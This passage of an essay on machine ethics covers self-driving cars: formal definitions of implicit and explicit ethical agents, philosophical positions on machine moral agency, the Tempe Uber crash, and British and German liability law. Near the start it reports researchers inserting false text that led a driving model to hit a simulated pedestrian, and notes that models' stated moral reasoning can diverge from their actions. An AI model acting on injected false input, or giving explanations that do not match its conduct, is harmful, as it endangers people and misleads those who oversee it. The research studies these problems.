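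Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text researchers inserted. It braked on an empty road when the text mentioned a pedestrian. When the text continuously said the road was clear, it hit a simulated pedestrian near the curb in all four trials, although it had always stopped for her without the false text. Even with the false text, it stopped for a car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues caution that Alpamayo had trained on real roads, and that the unfamiliar simulator probably made it rely on the text more than usual.

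In both studies, the model whose explanations matched its driving more closely was the one whose explanations influenced its driving less. An observer comparing explanations with behaviour would have trusted the wrong model. To discover this, the observer would have had to edit the text and run the software again.

Text that controls a car may still not be ethical reasoning. "Pedestrian ahead, so slow down" could express concern for a person or just describe an obstacle. The editing method could also help distinguish the two, for example by changing "child" to "cardboard box" while keeping the object's position and speed the same.

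Language models that discuss moral problems raise the same doubt. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 of them and found that they nearly always used the vocabulary of highly developed moral reasoning, whatever the dilemma, and that in some models the justification did not match the action chosen. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, use the term "facsimile problem" for the general difficulty that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) suggests challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that real reasoning would withstand this and an imitation would not. This should expose weak imitations, though a good enough one would also be able to defend each step.

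Brophy thinks this asks too much. He would treat moral justification as a public performance. If a machine reliably behaves well and gives reasons that people can examine and accept, then in his view it doesn't matter for deployment whether those reasons caused the behaviour. He has a point, since people also invent reasons after the fact, and passengers don't refuse to ride with taxi drivers because of it. But reasons are useful partly because they help others predict what someone will do next. If a driver says she slowed down because of a child, her passenger can expect her to slow down for the next one, but ORION's text gives no basis for a similar prediction.

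### Sifakis on looking inside the machine

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that behaviour alone can never show whether a machine reasons about ethics. People often present self-driving cars with versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose which of two groups to endanger, and then judge the cars' choices. Sifakis replies that a vehicle's path does not show that it recognised the alternatives, compared the consequences or noticed any dilemma. The vehicle may have followed a fixed rule or a statistical association, or responded arbitrarily, and people could still judge the outcome as right or wrong.

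Good behaviour that a safeguard enforces does not show that a machine reasons about ethics. If separate software blocks a car from running a red light, the car's stopping does not show that it recognises the prohibition. Sifakis calls the result of a broken safeguard a technical failure, not necessarily an unethical decision.

He would look instead at what the machine represents. He writes *knows(x, p)* to mean that machine *x* has the statement *p* stored in its knowledge base, whether or not *p* is true. *May(x, a)* means that the machine's stored norms permit action *a*. A machine then breaks a norm knowingly if

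does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a)),

that is, if it performs the action and represents it as forbidden. It breaks the norm unknowingly if

does(x, a) ∧ ¬knows(x, ¬may(x, a)).

The two cases can look identical to an observer on the street. A car might pass a stopped school bus because it ranks punctuality above the rule, which satisfies the first formula, or because someone has told it the bus's signals are off, which satisfies the second.

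The formulas are clear, but they apply to few current cars because they assume a knowledge base in which an inspector can look up a norm. Sifakis acknowledges that learned systems generally lack one, though his own proposed design would include it. Even if an inspector found a norm there, they would still need to trace how the machine reached its decision to show that it had used the norm. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) similarly want engineers to build systems that represent their norm-based decisions explicitly, so that others can verify them.

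### A definition for outside observers

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues take the opposite approach and want a definition that an outsider can apply. They argue that Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit agents is useless to regulators if drawing it requires examining a machine's internal logic, because the machines that matter most are too complex and opaque to examine.

Under this definition, a machine is an explicit agent in a particular situation if two conditions hold. First, the best available theory of its behaviour must sort its options into ethical and unethical ones and partly predict what it does. Second, nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical option. One example is a robotic floor cleaner near a toddler at the top of some stairs. If its maker can prove that it will never push the child, the cleaner is an implicit agent. If the maker can show only that it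 generally avoids such things because of the way it assesses its options, it is an explicit one.

They then give a more formal version, which uses four sets of actions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | All the actions available to the machine at that moment |
| G_α | The actions the machine treats as permitted |
| G_β | The actions we treat as permitted |
| C | The actions that would prove a defect, because the maker has promised they cannot happen |

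Two actions can also be ethically equivalent, either by the machine's standards (x ∼_α y) or by ours (x ∼_β y). The definitions assume that our standards are coherent, so that any action equivalent to a permitted one is also permitted. They also assume that no permitted action counts as a defect.

A machine is *implicitly* ethical in situation A if:

1. all the actions it permits are equivalent by our standards (x ∼_β y for all x and y in G_α);
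2. the actions it does not permit are exactly those that would prove a defect (A \ G_α = C);
3. it permits only what we permit (G_α ⊆ G_β).

A machine is *explicitly* ethical in situation A if:

1. whenever it permits an action, it permits every action that we consider equivalent (if x ∈ G_α and x ∼_β y, then y ∈ G_α);
2. it never treats an action we permit as equivalent to one we forbid (if x ∈ G_β and x ∼_α y, then y ∈ G_β);
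3. at least one wrong action would not prove a defect ((A \ G_β) \ C ≠ ∅).

The first two conditions for explicit agency concern the machine's ability to tell right from wrong, and the third allows for the machine to do wrong without malfunctioning.

No machine can meet both definitions in the same situation. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues prove this by contradiction, and the following proof is slightly shorter than theirs. Suppose a machine met both definitions. By the third condition for explicit agency, there is some wrong action, w, that is not in C. By the second condition for implicit agency, the machine permits everything outside C, so it permits w. By the third condition for implicit agency, the machine permits only what we permit, so we permit w too, which contradicts w being wrong.

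### The same car at a school bus

A car facing a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing can stop, creep forward or pass, so A = {stop, creep, pass}. Only stopping is right. If the car correctly treats stopping as permitted and the other two options as forbidden, G_α and G_β are both {stop}.

| | Maker promises the car will neither creep nor pass | Maker promises only that it will not pass |
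|---|---|---|
| Would prove a defect (C) | creep, pass | pass |
| Actions the car does not permit | creep, pass | creep, pass |
| Wrong actions that would not prove a defect | none | creep |
| Kind of agent | Implicit | Explicit |

With the first promise, the car rejects exactly those actions that would prove a defect, so it is an implicit ethical agent. With the second, creeping is wrong but would not prove a defect, so the car is an explicit ethical agent. The car's software, sensors and sorting of the options are the same in both cases, so a company could turn an implicit agent into an explicit one by changing what its brochure promises.

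Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say explicitly that the difference between a car built to cut air resistance and one built to decide whom to endanger lies in "the nature of our expectations", not in how either car is built. They ask whether people are relying on a guarantee or on the machine's own judgment, and the answer can differ between two identical cars.

A maker's promise about its car can also be evidence of how the car makes decisions. An honest maker can promise that a car will never creep only if it can foresee what the car will do. If the maker refuses because the car might creep to let an ambulance through, the car is making an assessment that its maker cannot fully predict. But a maker might also refuse because its lawyers are cautious, or because a loose wire sometimes releases the brakes. Unpredictability is a poor sign of ethical reasoning because mechanical faults can cause it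 too.

The definitions can also count a machine as explicitly ethical when an observer finds no sign that it sorts its options, which is harder to defend. In that case, the paper says to treat G_α as empty and to assume that the machine's equivalences are the same as ours. A car that cannot recognise school buses would then meet the first condition for explicit agency automatically, because an empty G_α permits nothing, and the second because we have assumed that it shares our equivalences. If its maker promises only that it will not pass, it also meets the third and counts as explicitly ethical. The researchers can't have intended this, since their informal account requires a theory that predicts the machine's behaviour in ethical terms. They describe the formal version as preliminary, and requiring positive evidence that the machine sorts its options would remove the problem.

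Dyrkolbotn and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on formally verified ethical choices, which Slavkovik wrote with Dennis, Fisher and a fourth researcher, as an example of *implicit* agency. This is surprising, because software of that kind, such as the verified aircraft controller, passes Moor's test for an explicit agent. But it is consistent with their standard, since nobody relies on a machine's judgment when a proof guarantees the outcome. By that standard, the verification that Arnold and Scheutz recommend could make a machine less of an ethical agent the more the verification succeeded, unless it guaranteed only which considerations the machine would take into account and left the decision open.

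So an observer can't use the 2018 definitions to tell whether a machine reasons about ethics, but can use them to identify when its maker has left an ethical matter to the machine, which a court may need to know.

### Defect or lack of care?

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues hold that when an implicit agent does something it should be unable to do, this is evidence of a defect. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, however intelligent it is, and the ordinary law on faulty products applies. Waymo treated its cars' behaviour in much the same way when it recalled them for passing stopped school buses.

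With an explicit agent, a bad outcome doesn't prove anything was broken. If the floor cleaner whose maker could offer no guarantee pushes the toddler down the stairs, the question is whether it had a good excuse, such as avoiding something worse. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues conclude that the law would need a standard of due care for the machine's own behaviour, similar to the one for people. They consider making someone pay for every injury regardless of care, but worry that this would discourage companies from developing such machines and give them little reason to reveal how the machines work.

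The difference matters to anyone the machine injures. If a car creeps past a school bus and hits a child, and its maker had promised that it would never creep, her family only has to show that it did. Without that promise, they would have to show that the car chose carelessly, by investigating decisions that even its engineers may not be able to explain. So a company could make itself harder to sue by promising less.

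Dyrkolbotn and colleagues partly guard against this by also describing C as whatever people can explain as a defect in the situation. A court could then count creeping as a defect even if the maker had never mentioned it. The car's classification would depend on what the public can reasonably expect of a car near schoolchildren rather than on the maker's wording.

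## Does ethical agency need a mind, and who answers for a machine without one?

A court can decide whether a car was defective, or whether its maker took enough care, without asking whether the car has a mind. Philosophers who discuss moral agency in machines must address that question because they disagree about whether a moral agent needs beliefs, intentions or feelings.

Their answers are easiest to compare by applying them to one case. In Austin, an empty Waymo drove past a stopped school bus on East Oltorf Street after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off.

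### Floridi and Sanders: morality without minds

Floridi and Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, an agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). An agent that can also do moral good or harm is a moral agent.

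Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes, shows why the level at which we observe a machine matters. Each box stands for a position and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, removes beads after a loss and adds some after a draw or a win, until the machine stops losing. An observer sees no learning in a single game but sees its play change over a whole tournament, so at that level Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. Anyone who can look inside the boxes finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

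Their best argument concerns two carers in a hospital. Both monitor a patient, adjust her treatment and learn from the results, but one kills her and the other cures her. One carer is a human and the other is a machine, though an observer at this level can't tell which is which. If the observer is willing to call both moral agents before finding out, it seems arbitrary to withdraw the label from one of them afterwards.

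Floridi and Sanders accept the objection that nobody can sensibly blame a machine, and they separate accountability from responsibility. They call an agent *accountable* for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and *responsible* only if it also has the intentions that make praise or blame appropriate. A search-and-rescue dog that treats its work as a game is accountable, but not responsible, for saving a life.

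The Austin car is interactive, and it is autonomous if, say, it can leave for a charging depot unprompted. Adaptability is harder to judge because it depends on the observer. A passenger on one trip would see no change in how the car drives. A resident who spent a year watching Waymos around school buses probably would, so the car looks like an agent to her. An engineer at Waymo knows that the company changed the software, so at that level the car did not adapt.

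Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes all levels equally good, since some serve a given purpose better. The engineer's level is plainly better for deciding who should prevent the next violation, and at that level the car is not an agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a similar point against them. It distinguishes the user's view from the designer's and argues that if nothing can modify the table that controls a machine, the machine is not a moral agent from the designer's view, so its designer bears full responsibility.

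They define an agent as morally good if all its actions respect a threshold that people choose, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is "never pass a stopped school bus", one mistake makes the car evil. A rate of violations would be a fairer measure, but somebody would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

### Sullins: apparent intentions and a role with duties

Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this view but asks for more. A robot is a moral agent if the answer to three questions is yes:

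- Is it significantly autonomous, in the engineering sense that nobody else directly controls it?
- Is its behaviour so complex that people are forced to explain it by an intention to do good or harm?
- Does its behaviour make sense only if it has a responsibility to some other moral agent?

Sullins argues that a robot's intentions and beliefs need only be apparent, because it would be unfair to demand a deeper kind that nobody can prove humans have.

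His favourite comparison is the guide dog, which he treats as a technology because people bred and trained it for a purpose. People praise the trainer's skill, but they praise the dog too. Similarly, he thinks a robot's programmers are partly responsible for what it does.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord disagrees, using the example of a robot called PERI that either holds a globe (good) or drops it (bad). PERI does whatever it is programmed to do, and adding a random element would make it unpredictable without making it free. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape people in much the same way. That is a good reply to the claim that a moral agent must be the ultimate author of its own values, but it is weaker against *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, which argues that robots lack the relevant autonomy because they are products of engineering.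 Unlike a child who grows up to reject what their parents taught them, PERI cannot reconsider whether dropping globes is bad.

The first of the three questions is already difficult to answer for the car on East Oltorf Street. Sullins excludes robots under remote control, even temporarily, and although the worker in Michigan did not steer the car, their answer determined what it did. On the second question, Waymo's engineers can explain the car's behaviour by its design, so they don't need to say that it "wanted" to get going, though that is a natural way to talk. The car fails the third most clearly. A taxi driver's job includes duties to other road users, but everything the car did can be explained without assuming that it believed it had such duties.

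Sullins concedes that no robot nurse yet meets all three conditions. Until one does, he would treat robots like guard dogs and give most of the praise or blame to their owners and operators. But he also thinks simpler robots with some autonomy and intentionality deserve moral consideration, so people need a good reason to destroy them. This seems wrong for a robotaxi, because scrapping a working one may be wasteful but doesn't wrong the car.

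### Johnson: moral entities but not moral agents

Johnson, in *Computer systems*, takes five conditions for action from standard philosophical accounts:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving.
3. The internal state causes the movement.
4. The movement has an effect.
5. The effect is on a patient, someone who can be helped or harmed.

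Computers can meet the last four conditions. The Austin car moved, its internal state caused the movement, and the movement affected children who could have been hurt. Johnson thinks the car fails the first condition because it has no mental states, including an "intending to act". To show what intention adds, she imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John formed the intention to act. She traces that difference to human freedom and admits that it is somewhat mysterious.

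Computers still matter morally in a way that rocks do not, because people made them to behave in certain ways. Johnson gives the example of a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldier who buried it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded, so treating the explosion like a rockfall would be a mistake. She says the same of a program that learns better ways to infect computers. If its maker and user can't foresee what it will do, that only means they are taking a risk.

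For Johnson, an action involving a machine combines a designer, an artefact and a user. On East Oltorf Street, Waymo was both designer and user, since it developed the driving system and ran the service, and there was no passenger. This makes the human side of the case unusually easy to identify.

Her argument against machine agency is weaker than her account of the human side. She writes that people have "no way of knowing" whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the morally relevant way, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. Not knowing whether the two are alike is a reason to be unsure about machine agency, not to rule it out.

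### Himma and the need for consciousness

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, writes that philosophers generally think a moral agent must be able to choose freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that each capacity requires consciousness. He adds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

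The point about punishment is a good one, since a fine might change what Waymo does but punishing the car makes no sense. It doesn't follow that only beings with feelings can act for moral reasons. People blame even a fraudster who feels no shame. Himma can answer that the fraudster is at least conscious, but then his argument no longer depends on pride and shame.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency doesn't require phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be in it. Semler accepts that a moral agent's information must be available for reasoning and memory, but argues that this can happen without feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without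 any special sensation of wanting. If beliefs, desires and intentions don't require feeling, then intentional action doesn't require it either.

Moral concepts are the harder case. Equality and democracy don't seem to require particular experiences, but Semler allows that other concepts are more closely tied to feeling. Critics hold that a being that has never felt pain cannot understand what inflicting it means. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can understand from her patients that it is terrible. But the doctor has felt other pains, while a machine would have to learn about all pain second-hand.

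Semler and Himma would probably agree that the Austin car was not a moral agent. Semler holds that toddlers can act but are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts, and there is no evidence that the car had any either. Semler and Himma disagree about whether a future machine would be a moral agent if it used moral concepts as well as people do but felt nothing.

| Position | What a moral agent needs | The car on East Oltorf Street |
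|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and the ability to do good or harm | A moral agent to someone who watches for a year, but not to Waymo's engineers |
| Sullins | Autonomy, apparent intentions and apparent duties | Not a full moral agent; it fails at least the third condition |
| Johnson | An intention to act that comes from freedom | A moral entity, and one part of an action by Waymo |
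| Himma | Free choice and moral knowledge, both of which presuppose consciousness | Not a moral agent |

### Which disagreements are about the word "agent"?

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Engineers can find out whether a car's software changes through its own experience. With more effort, they may be able to find out whether it represents children as people who can be hurt. Whether a machine could be conscious is also a question of fact, though there is no agreed test for consciousness.

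Floridi and Sanders's dispute with Johnson is largely verbal. Both sides hold that machines make a moral difference, that blaming them makes no sense, and that people should correct them when they cause harm, but Floridi and Sanders call the car a moral agent while Johnson calls it a moral entity. The authors also use "accountable" differently. Floridi and Sanders use it to mean being the source of an outcome, while Himma uses it to mean "morally responsible", so "the car is accountable" could be true in one paper and false in the other. Wandmacher's claim that Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all also depends partly on how "agent" is defined.

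Himma and Semler disagree more substantially, about whether moral understanding requires feeling. Both connect moral agency with moral responsibility, so they are talking about the same thing, and no test of a Waymo would settle the question.

A verbal dispute can still have practical effects. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a conference of philosophers and AI researchers, describes how computer scientists often call a program an agent without implying that it has a point of view or any real responsibility, while philosophers usually mean more by the word. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, point out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the company to the software. "The car misjudged the bus" suggests that the car made a mistake, while "Waymo let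 one reply from a remote worker release the car" identifies something that Waymo's managers could change. Johnson's vocabulary is therefore safer for public use, even though her argument against machine agency is incomplete.

### Is ethics like chess?

Moor disputes the claim that a machine must be conscious to make ethical decisions. People are conscious when they play chess, but a chess program can play well without consciousness. A task doesn't necessarily require a capacity just because people use that capacity to do it.

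Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019) uses the same comparison to separate good people from good acts. A good person needs good motives, but someone can do a good thing for no reason, or even for a bad one. Robots can therefore do good and bad things without being good or bad, just as people can discuss a chess program's strategy although the program does not know it is playing chess.

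The comparison works best when only the outcome matters. If the car behind a cyclist leaves enough room, she is equally safe whether or not it feels concern for her. A machine without feelings could plausibly judge that distance better than a tired human.

Unlike ethics, chess has a goal that everybody accepts, so nobody can reasonably dispute that a program has won when it checkmates its opponent. No rule book settles whether a car does the right thing when it protects a cyclist by delaying a bus full of passengers. Human drivers face the same problem, and being conscious doesn't solve it, since people often disagree about such cases.

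The comparison with chess fails when the motive is part of what people want, because a winning move is just as good no matter who makes it or why. If a care robot drops a patient and says "I'm sorry", the patient has not received an apology, because nobody regrets dropping him. Comforting the bereaved and forgiving someone also depend on the motive.

No one needs to answer for a bad move in chess, since the worst result is a lost game. Moor's reply therefore supports the claim that a mindless machine could choose well in traffic, but it doesn't help determine whom to blame when the machine chooses badly.

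### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he holds that as these machines become more complex and people have less direct control over them, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the machines do. The argument is that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and the makers and users of a learning machine cannot control or foresee everything it does. On this view the machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is responsible for some of the harms it causes.

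The second step is true, but an engineer who cannot predict what a car will do when it meets a particular bus can still control whether the company tests it with buses, how it monitors violations and how soon it takes cars off a route. This is Johnson's point about risk. People can blame a company for choosing to release a machine it doesn't fully understand.

A real gap in responsibility would arise only if a company tested thoroughly, responded quickly to every warning and still caused a harm that nobody could have expected. Such cases will probably occur, but they also occur without learning machines, as when a healthy driver has an unforeseeable first seizure and hits someone. Most people call that a terrible accident and accept that nobody is to blame. The victim still needs compensation, which the law can provide without finding anyone at fault.

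This gap is different from the difficulty of finding out who was responsible. Hundreds of people may contribute to a car's software, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that complex technologies make it harder to identify the right ones. In that case there are responsible people, but outsiders can't find them. Better records would help with that, but they wouldn't close a true gap.

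AIhub attributes the gap partly to the two meanings of "autonomy", one from engineering and one from philosophy. Someone who confuses them may wrongly conclude that because an autonomous car steers itself, it has also taken over responsibility from its makers.

### Nyholm: humans and cars acting together

In a 2018 article, the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed another way to avoid the gap. He accepts that a self-driving car has some agency, because it pursues goals within rules, based on how it represents its surroundings. But people set those goals, and they can stop the car or change how it works. The car also cannot discuss its reasons with a critic and change its behavior in response, so it is not a responsible agent. Nyholm concludes that the car collaborates with humans, who are in charge.

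If so, the useful question is which humans are in charge. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, and who monitors it over time and can update it. For a privately owned car with driver assistance, the driver is a strong candidate for the first two roles and the manufacturer for the last. For the Austin car, nearly all of these criteria point to Waymo. The remote worker made the immediate mistake, but Waymo's engineers decided how much weight to give a single answer.

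"Collaboration" may be too strong a word. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs adjust to each other because both know what they are trying to do, whereas a car adjusts to a remote worker's answer without any idea of a shared project. Johnson could describe the same events as people using a complicated tool. Nyholm's conclusion about responsibility holds under either description because it depends on what the humans control. It is hardest to apply when the person officially in charge has little real control.

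### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by such a car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over when necessary.

NTSB investigators found that the car, travelling at about 44 mph, had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

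With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Cruise crash, braking hard instead of waiting would have cut that to a little over 20 mph and given her a much better chance of surviving. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

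Vasquez had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

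In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserved some blame, because watching the road was her whole job. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never needs intervention, and Uber left her to do it alone at night. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

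There was no responsibility gap in Tempe, because several people could have prevented the death by making ordinary decisions differently. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was behind the wheel. By Nyholm's criteria, Vasquez was in charge of the car in the few seconds before the crash, but Uber's managers were in charge of almost everything that made the situation dangerous.

### Who answers under British and German law?

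Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent a repeat of that outcome. Once the government has authorised a car as self-driving, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but must still respond to a prompt to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a car needs no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark.

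Compensation is handled separately. Under a 2018 Act, when an automated vehicle injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove anything about the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Germany puts more of the burden on the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner. For decades, German keepers have been liable for injuries from the operation of their vehicles even when they did nothing wrong, except in events such as natural disasters. Compulsory insurance covers the cost. A 2021 law extended this arrangement to driverless cars in approved areas. It requires a human "technical supervisor", who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The manufacturer must design the car to protect human life above property without weighing people by personal characteristics.

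| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the driving | The authorised company, through fines and possible loss of authorisation | The keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer, each for their own duties |
| Who first pays an injured person | The insurer | The keeper, through the insurer |
| Human role in a driverless car | A licensed operator oversees the journey | A technical supervisor can stop the car and approve manoeuvres |
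| Status in 2026 | Law passed, with the full system planned for the second half of 2027 | In force since July 2021, with detailed rules since 2022 |

The German law also bears on the mistake in Austin. If the technical supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition instead. The worker in Michigan supplied false information rather than an order, so the rule might not apply. Still, a company that has to build a car that can override its supervisor can't easily blame everything on the supervisor.

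Britain's system is still mostly a plan. In June 2025 the government brought forward permits for small commercial pilots to spring 2026, but left the full system for 2027. In the European Union, a new product liability directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, and lets courts presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. That should help a family trying to show why a learned system drove as it did.

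California has had more robotaxis than either country but took longer to settle the simpler question of how to ticket one. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers send a notice of the violation to the company instead.

None of these laws treats the car as a moral agent, and none depends on whether it has a mind. They assign duties to people and companies, which can pay, change the software or lose their permits. Britain's Act goes further by making it a crime for a company to withhold important safety information from the authorities or give them false information, and prosecutors can also pursue individual managers. Cruise briefed officials without mentioning the dragging, and no theory of machine agency would have given them that information.

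## Should robots and cars be built to reason about ethics?

A law can hold a company responsible for its cars without requiring the cars to reason about ethics, so whether engineers should build explicit ethical agents is a separate question. Hardly anyone objects to implicit agents, such as a robot that stops when somebody steps in front of it. People disagree about whether some machines should also weigh ethical considerations themselves, and what they would do better if they did.

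### Why implicit agents might not be enough

Moor thinks aiming only for implicit agents is "to be content with too little". Moor argues that as robots become more autonomous, people will have to give them more ethical capabilities, "like it or not". For example, a relief robot would have to decide whom to help first after a hurricane.

He also considers the objection that nobody has a formula for ethics, so nobody could program one. He replies that people make good ethical decisions without a formula, and a robot could use an equivalent of whatever procedure they use. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since people aren't. The reply is fair, but it shows only that explicit agents may be possible, not that anyone needs them.

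Allen and colleagues argue that we need machines that can reason about ethics. Hundreds of engineers at different companies may contribute to one machine, so perhaps nobody can foresee how it will respond to new inputs. If it causes harm without knowing it, it may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but that doesn't protect the people it hurts. They conclude that such a machine must recognise possible harmful consequences and choose accordingly, which takes "something more than traditional product safety".

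This argument mostly supports giving machines foresight. A planner that predicts and avoids collisions already chooses its actions by the harm they would cause, even if it doesn't distinguish a child from a van. Allen and colleagues give a better example, a general-purpose robot that could help a stranger, but only by finishing a task for its owner late. Better sensors wouldn't be enough for it to decide whether the stranger's need outweighs the delay.

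### Must a safe car sometimes break the law?

A more practical argument is that strictly obeying traffic law can contribute to a crash. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an article in The Atlantic, describes a small branch sticking out into a highway. If nothing was coming the other way, a human driver would cross the double yellow line to go around it. A car that never crosses the line might stop dead, and the driver behind might run into it.

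Safety and the rules of the road usually require the same thing, as D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) note in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, but in exceptional situations they conflict. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, examine speeding and mounting the pavement as ways of breaking the rules to reduce risk. Suppose a car is overtaking a truck doing 45 mph on a road with a 50 mph limit. An oncoming car appears when the overtaking car still has to gain 75 feet on the truck before it can pull in. That takes about ten seconds at 50 mph, but less than four at 60 mph, plus the time needed to speed up.

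Reed and colleagues think the current rules don't suit automated cars, but that writing separate rules for them would be a mistake. They want government bodies, with input from citizens, to define "ethical goal functions" that the cars would use to choose between possible movements. A car that broke a rule because such a function ranked someone's safety above the rule could reasonably be called an explicit ethical agent.

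But engineers can write the exception for the branch in advance, so the car doesn't necessarily have to work out when to break the rule. They could let it cross the line if the oncoming lane is clear for long enough. Exceptions become harder to write when they depend on one another. A car might reasonably mount an empty pavement to let an ambulance through, but engineers would also have to decide what it should do if someone is walking 100 feet away, or is in a wheelchair and can't step aside quickly. The more conditions they have to add, the more sense it makes to give the car the reason for the rule, which is to protect people on the pavement.

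Letting software rank one aim above another is also risky. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because their software prioritized clearing the way over staying still. A car that is allowed to break some rules should therefore have others that it can never break, and it should record each exception so that the authorities can check it.

### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

The best-known reason for giving cars an ethics is the unavoidable crash, in which a car will hit someone whatever it does and can only affect whom it hits. Writers usually present this as a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and its driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver should switch tracks. In a later variant, the only way to save the five is to push a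 bystander off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people think that would be wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five.

Philosophers use such pairs of cases to find out what matters besides the number of deaths. According to LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, Foot was discussing abortion and the doctrine of double effect, not designing a test for vehicles. Dennis and Fisher's smart home ruled out an evacuation because of the same doctrine.

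The largest attempt to apply the problem to cars is the Moral Machine, an online game that Awad and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Each player saw a series of unavoidable accidents involving a driverless car, with two possible outcomes for each, and picked the outcome they preferred. The scenarios tested nine preferences:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- the young or the elderly
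- men or women
- the fit or the less fit
- people of higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- pedestrians crossing legally or jaywalkers
- staying on course or swerving

Some scenarios also included characters such as doctors, criminals and pregnant women.

*The Moral Machine experiment* gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants generally spared humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Most also preferred to spare law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers, according to MIT News. Countries fell into three clusters with different preferences. For example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that included many Asian countries.

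### Germany's rule against choosing by personal features

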